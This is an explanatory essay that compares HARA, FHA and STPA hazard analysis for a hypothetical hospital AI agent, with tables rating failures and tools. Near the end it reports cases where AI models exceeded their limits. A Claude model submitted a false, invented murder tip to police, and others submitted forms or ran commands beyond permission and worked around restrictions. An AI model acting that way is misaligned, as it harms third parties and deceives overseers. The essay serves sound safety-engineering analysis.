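Analysts also have to consider functions together, because failures that are minor or major separately may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. This matters for an agent because one model performs all its tasks. If it misreads a dose, it may put the wrong figure in both the medication list and the letter that the patient could have used to spot the mistake.

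### No general discount for rare use

In HARA, a deadly failure can drop from ASIL D to ASIL B because the dangerous situation takes up little of the operating time. FHA makes no such reduction. Suppose braking after landing takes one minute of a two-hour flight, or 0.8% of the time, which HARA would rate E2 by duration. In FHA, an unannounced loss of braking is still catastrophic, and the function gets DAL A.

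The FAA applies the same principle to its probability targets by not letting manufacturers average a risk that exists in only one phase over the whole flight. On a ten-hour flight, averaging would turn a 10⁻⁸ probability of a landing failure into 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the FAA requires 10⁻⁹ per flight instead. If the hospital averaged the risk of database maintenance over all 1,000 daily tasks, each of its five maintenance jobs could be 200 times as likely to fail as the target allows for a single task.

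Manufacturers get limited credit for rare outside conditions. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some of these conditions, and manufacturers can combine them with the probability of an independent failure. For conditions that the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flying on instruments, they should usually assume a probability of 1. Credit is also limited for protective equipment. A cargo fire system is needed only if there is a fire, but any single failure that disables it should still meet the requirements for a major failure condition.

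A drawback of ignoring frequency is that a function staff use once a year gets the same rigour as one they use every hour, although a fault triggered by use will do less harm in the rarely used function. The advantage is that the level does not depend on usage figures that may be wrong. For example, the hospital agent's destructive database command would get the same DAL however the analyst measured exposure.

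### Announced and unannounced failures

A failure is announced if the crew learns of it when it happens, from a warning or from the way the aircraft behaves. The FAA calls an unannounced failure latent. It treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, which manufacturers should classify as major unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers must also assess false alarms.

The manufacturer can treat the crew's response to a warning as successful once it has verified that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time, provided that the workload is not excessive. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so FHA has no equivalent of HARA's 99% and 90% limits for controllability. The FAA also warns manufacturers not to use crew action as a substitute for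 good design.

Some of an agent's failures produce an error message. For example, the program that runs the agent can display one if the patient database is unreachable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to search records of agents' runs for errors. The paper's list of error types includes timeouts and failed calls to other programs, which software can readily detect. It also includes wrong reasoning or calculation, which need not produce an error message.

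When the hospital agent enters 50 mg for an order of 5 mg, the ordinary software works correctly. The database accepts a valid entry, and the agent reports that it has updated the list, probably in the same words it would have used for the right dose. For FHA, a confident wrong output is therefore an unannounced failure, because the system gives no warning, even though a nurse may happen to notice the mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can also spread by becoming an incorrect tool call and influencing later steps.

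Asking the model how sure it is would not solve the problem, because the misreading that produced the wrong dose can also produce a confident answer, so the warning may fail together with the function. Where an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the FAA requires that it be extremely improbable for the failure and the loss of its warning to occur together, which is hard to achieve if both have the same cause. A separate program that compared each entry with the doctor's order would give a much better warning. If the program's failure counted as major, it would need DAL C.

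Periodic checks are a weaker remedy, and the FAA considers them undesirable where practical and reliable monitoring is available. If the hospital audited its medication lists once a week, the agent would make 1,050 updates between audits.

### Rating the hospital agent by analogy

The FAA's classes describe effects on aircraft, flight crew and passengers. To apply them to a hospital, we can read "aircraft" as the hospital's ability to treat patients safely, "crew" as its staff and "passengers" as its patients.

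| Task | Failure condition | Class | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update medication lists | Potentially fatal dose for one patient, unnoticed | Hazardous | B |
| Update medication lists | New orders go unrecorded, unnoticed | Catastrophic | A |
| Update medication lists | Agent is unavailable and staff know | Minor | D |
| Carry out database maintenance | Every patient's record corrupted, unnoticed | Catastrophic | A |
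| Carry out database maintenance | Every record deleted, and staff know at once | Hazardous | B |
| Change appointments | Urgent appointment cancelled, unnoticed | Hazardous | B |
| Draft letters | Patient told the wrong day to stop a blood thinner | Hazardous | B |
| Draft letters | Thank-you letter to a donor contains a mistake | No safety effect | E |
| Pay invoices | Invoice paid twice | No safety effect | E |

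The wrong dose is hazardous because it could kill one person. Corruption of every record is catastrophic because staff would go on trusting the records, and several patients could die before anyone suspected the cause. Deletion of the same records fits "hazardous" because the hospital would lose a lot of capability and staff would have much more work. Doctors would know the information was missing and could ask patients, call pharmacies and find paper copies. This rating assumes that the hospital can restore the data before two people die.

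An announced outage has the lowest severity rating of the medication failures because staff can write the 150 daily updates themselves. An unannounced outage is much more serious because staff would believe the agent was still recording orders, and many patients could keep receiving drugs that their doctors had stopped.

If unnoticed corruption of every record is catastrophic, the rule against single failures requires the hospital to ensure that a mistake by the agent can't cause it without a second, independent failure. Another copy of the same model would be a poor safeguard, since it might well make the same mistake.

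Unlike HARA, FHA separates one death from several, but its dividing line comes from aircraft that may carry hundreds of people. The military standard MIL-STD-882E puts a single death in its highest class, and so does *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for general AI models. That scale separates harm to a few people from harm to many only for lesser harms. A hospital that considered one patient's death catastrophic would assign level A to the wrong dose.

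*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts the four severity classes of MIL-STD-882E to AI agents and defines them by operational damage. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process and requires staff to halt automated processing, while software can handle a negligible one. These classes determine who deals with a failure after it happens, whereas the classes in FHA determine how carefully engineers build the function.

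The ratings also depend on how far the analyst follows the consequences. Wasson and colleagues judged severity by what could happen one event later. In one of their scenarios, an air taxi loses radio contact with air traffic control and nearly collides with another aircraft. They rated the loss of contact hazardous rather than catastrophic because the pilot first had to misjudge the situation and steer the wrong way. Similarly, a wrong dose is one event from a death if a nurse gives drugs straight from the list, but two if a pharmacist has to miss the error first. An analyst could therefore lower the class by dividing the same chain into smaller events, much as narrow descriptions of situations can lower exposure in HARA. The FAA's definition of a failure condition makes this harder because it includes consequential as well as direct effects.

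### Where the analogy fails

The main difficulties in applying FHA to a language model come from the method's assumptions about the aircraft's functions, flights and crew, rather than from the model's complexity. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but only a few kinds of failure matter to the crew: false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all. An analyst can describe the ways a medication list can fail just as briefly.

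Aviation analysts expect to complete their list of functions, at least for practical purposes. Wasson and colleagues found missing functions when they worked through accident scenarios. The near-collision, for example, showed that they needed a function for keeping aircraft apart. They expected such discoveries to become rarer and eventually stop, though they conceded that in theory the work is never done. The hospital agent, however, acquires a new function whenever a clerk asks for something new. The Ministry of Defence warns that hazard identification may be incomplete if the description omits a function. The analyst is certain to omit some of the agent's functions unless they rate something more stable than tasks, such as the tools.

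It is also hard to find an equivalent of flight phases for an AI agent. Every flight has a take-off and a landing, and analysts know what the aircraft will be doing in each. The effect of a wrong dose depends on the drug, the patient's kidneys and how soon the next drug round is, and these combine in too many ways to list. Aviation has a similar problem when an aircraft runs off a runway. The damage depends on nearby obstacles and the firmness of the ground, but no manufacturer can study every airport. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore classes the event by the aircraft's speed as it leaves the runway. A hospital could choose a similar substitute, such as the number of records that a command changes.

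Pilots train for failures and follow written emergency procedures, but hospital staff may have no training in what to do when an agent fails. Wasson and colleagues faced a similar problem with air taxis, which did not yet have standard procedures. They raised the loss of outside communications from its usual class, major, to hazardous, because an unprepared pilot would have more to do and less idea of what was happening. By the same reasoning, the "minor" rating for an announced outage of the hospital agent holds only if staff have practised working without it. If the agent has done all the updates for a few years, the outage might be major.

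Finally, an agent has no natural unit like the flight hour. The target for a hazardous failure condition is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the hospital counts the hours the agent runs, this target allows one unnoticed, potentially fatal dose about every 1,140 years. If it applies the same number to each medication update, the limit is one about every 183 years. If it divides the work among 200 copies and counts every copy's hours, the limit is one in less than six years, although the patients and the workload are the same. A fleet of 200 aircraft also accumulates hours 200 times as fast as one aircraft, but it does so by making more flights.

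Aviation analysts also use the flight to decide which deaths to count together. Suppose the agent misreads micrograms as milligrams for a certain drug, and one patient dies on Monday and another on Thursday. An analyst who treats these as two errors would classify each as hazardous, but one who treats them as a single undetected fault would classify it as catastrophic, which raises the DAL from B to A. Counting by fault makes more sense for software, because the same kind of request can trigger the same mistake again. Level B is therefore justified for a wrong dose only if the hospital would discover the fault before it killed a second patient.

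## STPA, and how the three methods compare

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed it because accidents can happen even when no part of a system has failed. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing-leg sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but it was missing from the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

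HARA and FHA would both have listed an early engine shutdown as a failure and given it a high rating, but they might not have shown how it could happen. STPA shows in detail how an accident could come about, but it doesn't produce an integrity level.

### Step one: losses and hazards

Analysts first ask the stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything they value, so the hospital's list need not stop at injury:

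- L-1: A patient dies or is injured.
- L-2: Confidential patient information leaks.
- L-3: The hospital loses money.

The invoice paid twice, which got the lowest rating from both HARA and FHA, therefore counts from the start.

Analysts then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas explain the distinction with a nuclear power plant. Its designers cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The description of a hazard should not name a component. "The agent enters the wrong dose" is therefore a possible cause of a hazard, and the hazards themselves are broader:

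- H-1: The medication list that nurses use differs from the doctors' current orders (L-1).
- H-2: Staff cannot see a patient's record when they need it (L-1).
- H-3: Patient information reaches someone who has no right to it (L-2).
- H-4: The hospital pays money that it does not owe (L-3).

The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, which analysts can subdivide later. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, inverting H-1 gives the constraint that the list nurses use must match the doctors' current orders. Analysts can also add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as requiring staff to discover any difference before the next drug round.

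### Step two: the control structure

Next, analysts model the system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses commands using a process model, its representation of the current situation. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent is probably the text it is working from, including the request, the records it has opened and its tool results, together with what the language model learned in training.

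Part of the hospital's control structure might look like this:

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Sign, change or stop an order | Clerk | None until the next ward round |
| Clerk | Request an update | Agent | The agent's report that it has finished |
| Agent | Update medication list | Patient records | The database's message that it accepted the entry |
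| Pharmacist | Correct an entry | Patient records | The list, but perhaps not the order |
| Nurse | Give a drug | Patient | The patient's condition |

The model already shows a problem, because none of this feedback includes a comparison of the entry with the order. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. In their aircraft example, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs to detect skids, which it can do from the wheel speeds. Similarly, the agent has to keep the list in line with the orders, so it needs access to the current order, and it should read the signed order rather than rely on the clerk's summary.

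Analysts also look for controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same component. The hospital agent can change patient records through the records tool and through the command line. If it restores an old copy of a table during maintenance, it may undo the medication updates it made that morning.

Analysts who draw a control structure do not assume that anyone obeys a command or that feedback is accurate. Including the pharmacist means only that the hospital has given pharmacists a way to correct entries. Analysts still have to ask what happens if the pharmacist makes no correction or a wrong one.

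The control structure can extend upwards to managers and regulators. MIT lists a 2025 study that applied STPA to health software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including programs that advise doctors. It found recurring weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback and a lack of ownership of the software's clinical rules. A hospital that uses an agent would likewise need to decide who is responsible for the agent's standing instructions.

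### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the four forms that analysts consider for every command. For "update medication list", each form can lead to H-1.

| Form | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not update the list after a doctor stops a drug. | The agent must record every signed order before the next drug round or tell staff that it has not. |
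| Given, and causes a hazard | The agent enters a drug or dose that differs from the patient's signed order. | Every entry must match a signed order for that patient before nurses can act on it. |
| Wrong time or order | The agent applies two orders in the wrong sequence, so the old dose replaces the new one. | The agent must never replace an entry with an older order. |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops after entering seven of a patient's twelve drugs. | Nurses must be able to tell that a list is incomplete until the agent has finished it. |

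Whether an action is safe depends on its context. Entering 50 mg is correct if that is the ordered dose, but it may be fatal if the order is for 5 mg.

The fourth form applies only to commands that last for some time, and Mylius marks it as not applicable to a command that resets an agent's memory. Writing a single database entry also has no meaningful duration. But the form can apply when an agent updates a long list through a dozen tool calls, because the program running the agent may reach its limit on rounds after the seventh call and leave the update unfinished.

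The second form also covers an update made to the wrong patient's list because a clerk gave the wrong name, a case HARA arguably leaves out. It also covers an update nobody requested, such as a change the agent makes to a record while drafting a letter.

These four forms are similar to the questions that analysts ask about each function in FHA, and a careful FHA could find most of the failures in the table. STPA's main addition at this step is that analysts ask the same questions about every command in the structure, including those that people give. For example, a doctor may sign a new order without cancelling the old one.

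Automating a task can increase the number of unsafe control actions to prevent. In a 2016 analysis of automated parking, which MIT also lists, concepts with high levels of automation had 50% more of them. Automation made some driver errors less important, but it introduced new kinds of driver error as well as errors by the automated system.

### Step four: loss scenarios

Finally, analysts work out why each unsafe control action might occur. They also consider how a safe command could fail to have its intended effect. A patient whose order is for 5 mg might receive 50 mg in several ways:

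- The model misreads "5.0 mg" as "50 mg".
- The clerk's request contains the wrong dose, and the agent never opens the order.
- The agent reads an order for 50 mg at 11:58, the doctor reduces it to 5 mg at noon, and the agent enters 50 mg at 12:02.
- The agent enters 5 mg correctly, but the nurse is using a list printed that morning.

In the last two scenarios, nothing has broken and nobody has misread anything. Each scenario also needs a different remedy. Rereading the order just before making the entry would help with the change at noon, but not with the printed list. FHA covers all four scenarios with a single row for an unnoticed, potentially fatal dose. That row is enough to assign a level, but developers can't work out from it what to build.

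Two studies of AI agents inside AI companies show what this step can add. Mylius considered a research agent that might leak its company's code and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. One of his examples is an agent that stores information in ordinary files and so keeps it after a memory reset. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found that delays can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective. In the hospital, a pharmacist might send the right correction ten minutes after the nurse has given the dose.

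Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and sets of hazards. STPA therefore does not remove the disagreement that Khastgir and colleagues found among experts using HARA, but it shifts some of that disagreement from the ratings to the model, which other people can at least inspect.

### Adding a rating

None of the four steps produces an integrity level, but analysts can add a rating fairly easily. Leveson and Thomas note that stakeholders can rank the losses. Every unsafe control action traces to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so analysts can give each unsafe control action the rank of the worst loss it can lead to. The corresponding safety constraint gets the same rank, much as a safety goal in HARA gets the ASIL of its hazard. *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process* (Mallya, 2015) explores how to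 combine STPA and HARA for cars.

The hospital would first have to divide L-1, because it covers both bruises and deaths and so doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. It would also have to borrow a scale of rigour, since STPA has none. With aviation's levels, the ratings might be as follows.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Worst loss | Borrowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the wrong dose | H-1 | One patient dies | DAL B |
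| Agent fails to record that a doctor has stopped a drug | H-1 | One patient dies | DAL B |
| Agent deletes current patient records | H-2 | Several patients die | DAL A |
| Agent pays an invoice twice | H-4 | The hospital loses money | Depends on the stakeholders' ranking |

These ratings are close to those from FHA, as expected, since both are based only on severity. The exception is the deletion, which got level B in FHA on the assumption that staff would notice at once and restore the data in time. In STPA, restoring the data is another control action that could come too late, so an analyst tracing the worst case should not rely on it.

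The weakness of this approach is that almost anything can lead to a death in a bad enough environment. If the agent pays a supplier late, the supplier might withhold a drug that a patient urgently needs. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson concedes that worst-case analysis gives every event a high severity, while an analysis of the expected case may be too optimistic. The hospital could exclude far-fetched chains of events, but it would then be judging their likelihood.

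### Leveson's objections to likelihood

Leveson's article is about the risk matrix, a table that combines the severity of an event with its probability. She argues that nobody can predict the probability accurately for a new system, especially one that depends on software. Past data describe older designs, and people will change how they use the new system. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they cannot easily think of a cause.

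Leveson's main example is an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessors rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, and the only safeguards they considered were duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware does not help if both copies have the same design error. The assessors also looked at failures one at a time and often assumed that the crew would respond correctly. Using STPA, Leveson's group found realistic and relatively likely scenarios for all the failures that the assessors had dismissed as improbable.

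The group found similar gaps in the official assessment of a naval vessel's positioning system. The vessel went into service anyway, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like one of the group's STPA scenarios. She describes this evidence as anecdotal, and it comes from her own group's projects.

These objections apply only partly to HARA and FHA. Neither uses the probability of a software failure to set the level. HARA does use exposure, but a hospital can measure that by counting how often staff ask for database maintenance, even if it cannot predict how often the agent will get it wrong. The count may become outdated as staff find new uses for the agent, a problem that FHA avoids.

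Leveson has a separate objection that applies to all integrity levels. She argues that almost all accidents involving software result from flawed requirements, which rigorous development will not correct. If the hospital forgets to require that the agent handle changed orders, the developers could build and test the agent to level A without correcting the omission.

This is a good reason to do STPA before assigning levels, but a weaker reason to abandon levels altogether. Once the hospital requires every entry to match a signed order, somebody still has to decide how thoroughly to check that the agent meets that requirement, such as whether to test it on a hundred orders or a hundred thousand.

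### Why a budget needs a ranking

A full STPA can produce far more findings than developers can treat with equal care. One study on MIT's list, of how US laboratories exchange diagnostic data, identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios. If the hospital has money for three months of testing, it must decide which constraints to test most thoroughly. Dividing the time equally would probably be a mistake, because the invoices would get as much attention as the medication lists.

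Leveson accepts the need to allocate effort and proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well controls can enforce the safety constraints. Her 2019 article suggests four ranks, which the hospital could apply to the order that changed at noon.

| Rank | Available control | Example for the changed order |
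|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Design eliminates the cause | An ordinary program copies doses from current orders, and the agent cannot enter them |
| 2 | Design reduces or controls the cause | The agent rereads the order immediately before making an entry |
| 3 | Design or procedures detect the cause and limit the harm | A program compares entries with current orders and alerts a pharmacist |
| 4 (weakest) | Only training and procedures are available | The hospital tells staff to watch for changed orders |

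Leveson suggests developers could also combine several controls or grade how well each one works. For a NASA study of future space missions, her group scored possible designs by how severe their hazards were and how effectively, cheaply and easily engineers could mitigate them. A 2021 MIT thesis by Gregorian and Yoo develops a risk matrix using a similar approach.

The ranks are easier to justify than invented probabilities, but they still require judgement, since a pharmacist's routine check could fall under rank 3 or rank 4. As in HARA, a safeguard built into the agent should not lower the agent's own integrity level. The hospital could therefore set the level from the worst loss and use the strength of controls only to decide which parts of the design to improve first.

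### Turning constraints into rules for an agent

Some constraints can become rules that software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving such rules with an adapted form of STPA. The analyst starts with what each stakeholder values, inverts those values into losses, and looks for agent behaviour that could cause those losses. As described in the paper, this version has no explicit control structure and does not go through the four forms of unsafe control action.

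Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting but reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. Every tool works correctly, and the harm comes from using them together.

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from this example. Emails must not include private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone affected by a change. They then turn each requirement into a more precise rule:

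- The first rule restricts the flow of data. Event details are private to people who are not attending, and anything the agent derives from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient.
- The second restricts the sequence of tools. After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each attendee.

A program separate from the model would inspect each tool call before executing it. Depending on the rule, it could block the call, allow it, require another call to follow, or ask the user to confirm. To apply the rules, the program needs to know which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so that tools must supply labels with this information.

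The paper tests the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The Alloy software searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that breaks a rule. Without the proposed policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people safely.

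This check covers the logic of the rules in a simplified model, without a running language model, and cannot detect whether a tool has labelled its data correctly. If the calendar mislabels the medical appointment as public, the email complies with the rule. The paper is a proposal without benchmark results, and it leaves building the enforcement program and evaluating it on real tools to future work. The proposal is also limited to agents with specific tasks, because the paper describes precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents as difficult to state.

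Some of the hospital's constraints would fit this scheme well. A sequence rule could require the agent to open the patient's signed order immediately before every medication update. But the agent could follow that rule and still copy 5 mg as 50 mg. To prevent this, the enforcement program would have to compare the two doses, or copy the dose directly instead of having the model write it.

### Does STPA find more?

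Leveson and Thomas state that in every evaluation comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found, and many more. Much of the evidence comes from people who developed or teach STPA.

In 2014 Leveson's group at MIT published a comparison of STPA with ARP 4761, the aviation guide that covers FHA. The group applied STPA to the guide's own worked example, an aircraft wheel brake system. Fabre's *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014) quotes the group's conclusion that STPA identified hazards missing from the original analysis, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The group repeated the argument in a later paper, *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*.

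When engineers discussed the result on a mailing list, Matthew Squair noted that the comparison was only with the worked example. Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising too far from it. A guide may also simplify its example for teaching, so a professional team might still find a hazard that is missing from the example.

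The MIT group described STPA's goal as finding scenarios that designers can eliminate or control, whereas ARP 4761 is meant to show that a system meets reliability goals. The group did not claim that STPA could replace the rest of the aviation process. Manufacturers would still need to verify the requirements STPA produces under standards such as DO-178C, whose objectives depend on the DAL. They can therefore use STPA to improve the requirements and FHA to set the DAL.

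A later comparison is more convincing because neither team knew what it was supposed to find. Jamal and colleagues (2022) studied a fertilizer plant that had already had an accident. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analyzed it with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. Another team later applied STPA, using only the design information available before opening and knowing nothing about the accident. According to Leveson's 2026 paper, the HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team's recommendations would have prevented the accident, according to the study's abstract. However, the study covered only one system, and John Thomas, one of its authors, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that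 the published ones have weaknesses.

Aviation regulators have also tried STPA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies applied the method to real systems. They found flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked, and they recommended adding STPA to safety assessments. However, the exercises were limited in scope, and many of the findings came from surveys of the participants. The FAA did not yet have guidance for manufacturers who wanted to submit an STPA-based assessment.

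The same report advises that an STPA team include a facilitator, typically with years of experience, which a hospital may find difficult to arrange. But the analysis itself need not be a huge project. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### The three methods side by side

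The hospital can use HARA and FHA to determine how much rigour a task needs, and STPA to determine what the agent must and must not do. The table includes the severity ranking as an optional addition to STPA.

| | HARA | FHA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit analysed | A malfunction in an operating situation | A failure condition, by phase of flight where the effect differs | A control action in a context |
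| What analysts rate | Severity, exposure and controllability | Severity of the effect | Nothing, unless they add a ranking of losses |
| Role of likelihood | Exposure measures how often the dangerous situation arises | None in setting the level, but hardware has separate probability targets | None |
| Role of human intervention | Can lower the ASIL by up to two levels | Can lower the severity class if people know about the failure and can respond | Analysts examine people's actions for ways they could be unsafe |
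| Output | Safety goals with an ASIL | Failure conditions with a class and a DAL | Safety constraints and loss scenarios |
| Wrong dose in a medication list | ASIL B, C or D, depending on how reliably a pharmacist catches it | DAL B, or A if the same fault could kill a second patient before anyone finds it | Every entry must match a signed order; worst loss is one death |
| Destructive database command | ASIL D if exposure is a frequency, B if it is a share of time | DAL A if records are corrupted unnoticed, B if they are deleted and staff know at once | The agent must not delete or alter current records during maintenance; worst loss is several deaths |

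## What to rate when the tasks cannot be listed

HARA and FHA both begin with a list of functions, so they identify no failure conditions and set no integrity level for a request outside the hospital's five listed tasks, such as merging two duplicate patient files. STPA begins with losses, but analysts still have to name the commands the agent can give.

The hospital could forbid unlisted tasks, rate the agent's tools instead of its tasks, use software to generate a list of hazards from instructions, or analyse each instruction when it arrives. It could combine these approaches, but not all of them provide an integrity level. Developers need the level before they build the agent, so they can't get it by analysing instructions that arrive once the agent is in use.

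### Restricting the operating domain

Developers of automated cars state an operating domain, the conditions, uses and permissions for which they designed the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which Heidy Khlaaf wrote for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, extends the idea to general AI models. Khlaaf argues that the risk of a general model is intractable without a stated domain, because the model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certify a generic vehicle for every purpose.

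Khlaaf therefore calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Two uses may share a hazard but differ in its causes and consequences. If the hospital agent confuses two patients called Lee, one might get the other's letter or, in another use, the other's drugs.

Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing a domain: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in combinations of these categories. In one of the report's examples, a skin cancer classifier misses a cancer on darker skin because its training data represents some groups poorly. A similar entry for the hospital might combine a patient's age with a clerk's incomplete request and describe a child who receives an adult dose.

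The categories help analysts find hazards within a use, but they are too coarse to limit an agent. The single application "human health" in Khlaaf's list would cover both a thank-you letter and a change to a patient's chemotherapy. The hospital would have to state its domain more narrowly, perhaps as the five tasks in its table. An analyst would then have to assess the merging of patient files before anyone could ask the agent to do it. This is the cleanest solution in theory, but the hospital would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from a general agent.

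A narrow domain can still allow free-form instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies HARA to SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The paper lists five functions and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. This gives only 45 combinations, because a car can do only a few things however its passenger phrases a request.

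One of the five functions is to reject dangerous instructions. A similar function would let HARA cover a clerk's mistaken request to the hospital agent, because obeying the request would then be a malfunction. Yu and colleagues also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. These are needed because a car that rejected every instruction would never crash but also wouldn't reach its destination.

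Their case study shows how to organise a safety argument for such a car, and the nine situations are just those the researchers considered normal in driving. The hospital agent is harder to confine because the boundary of "medication updates" depends on what a clerk's sentence means, whereas a car can use maps and sensors to tell whether it is on a motorway. If the hospital states the boundary only in the agent's instructions, it relies on the model both to interpret the boundary correctly and to stay within it.

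### An assigned task does not bound the harm

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that written instructions can be a weak limit on what a model does. In an automated test in July 2026, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police, and the model used it to submit a false tip.

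An analyst who rated the assigned task would probably have called it harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the developers' instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. In the tip, the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

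Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the actual harm was small. But a hazard analysis rates the harm that could follow, and a believable tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person. The failure was also unannounced in FHA's sense, because the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks after the model submitted the form.

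A longer list of prohibitions would have closed this gap but would not have covered all the incidents. One Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Other models ran commands on outside servers or accessed data they had no permission to use. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The assigned task can therefore be part of the cause, because the model does the harm in order to finish the task.

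Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it assessed earlier incidents in cybersecurity exercises. The models kept to the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop, but they still took harmful actions. The company considers that behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

All the October cases come from Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, and the company says those it has found had minimal impact. They show that an analyst cannot identify the worst outcome from the description of the task, but they are not evidence of how often a hospital's agent would do such things. Anthropic is changing its training in response, but it also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Without that access, a model cannot submit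 a form to the police, whatever its instructions.

### Rating the tools

An agent can affect the world only through its tools, so an analyst can rate the tools instead of the tasks. The analyst then asks what the agent could do with each tool, rather than what staff will ask for. For the hospital agent, the classes from FHA might give these levels.

| Tool | What the agent can change | Worst failure condition | DAL |
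|---|---|---|---|
| Email | What one recipient is told | A patient stops a blood thinner on the wrong day | B |
| Calendar | When patients are seen | An urgent appointment disappears unnoticed | B |
| Patient records | Drugs, doses and allergies | New orders go unrecorded, unnoticed | A |
| Payments | The hospital's money | The hospital pays an invoice twice | E |
| Command line | Anything its account can reach | Every record is corrupted, unnoticed | A |

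This list covers requests that nobody foresaw. For example, to merge two patient files, the agent has to use the patient records tool. If the files belong to different people with the same name, nurses may see the wrong allergies, but the hospital has already assigned that tool to level A, which calls for the greatest rigour. The list also covers actions that nobody requested, such as changing a record while drafting a letter.

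The ratings depend on limits that developers can build into the tools. Email gets level B, assuming that each message goes to one patient and that the hospital would discover a repeated mistake before it killed a second patient. If the tool could write to every patient at once, one wrong message could kill several people, and the level would be A. The hospital can test a limit on recipients, unlike a habit of asking only for ordinary letters.

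Rating by tool loses some useful detail. The thank-you letter now gets level B because it uses the same tool as the letter about the blood thinner. The hospital could rate the two letters differently by providing two email tools with separate permissions, one that can write to patients and one that can write only to donors. Telling the agent which letters are important would not be enough on its own.

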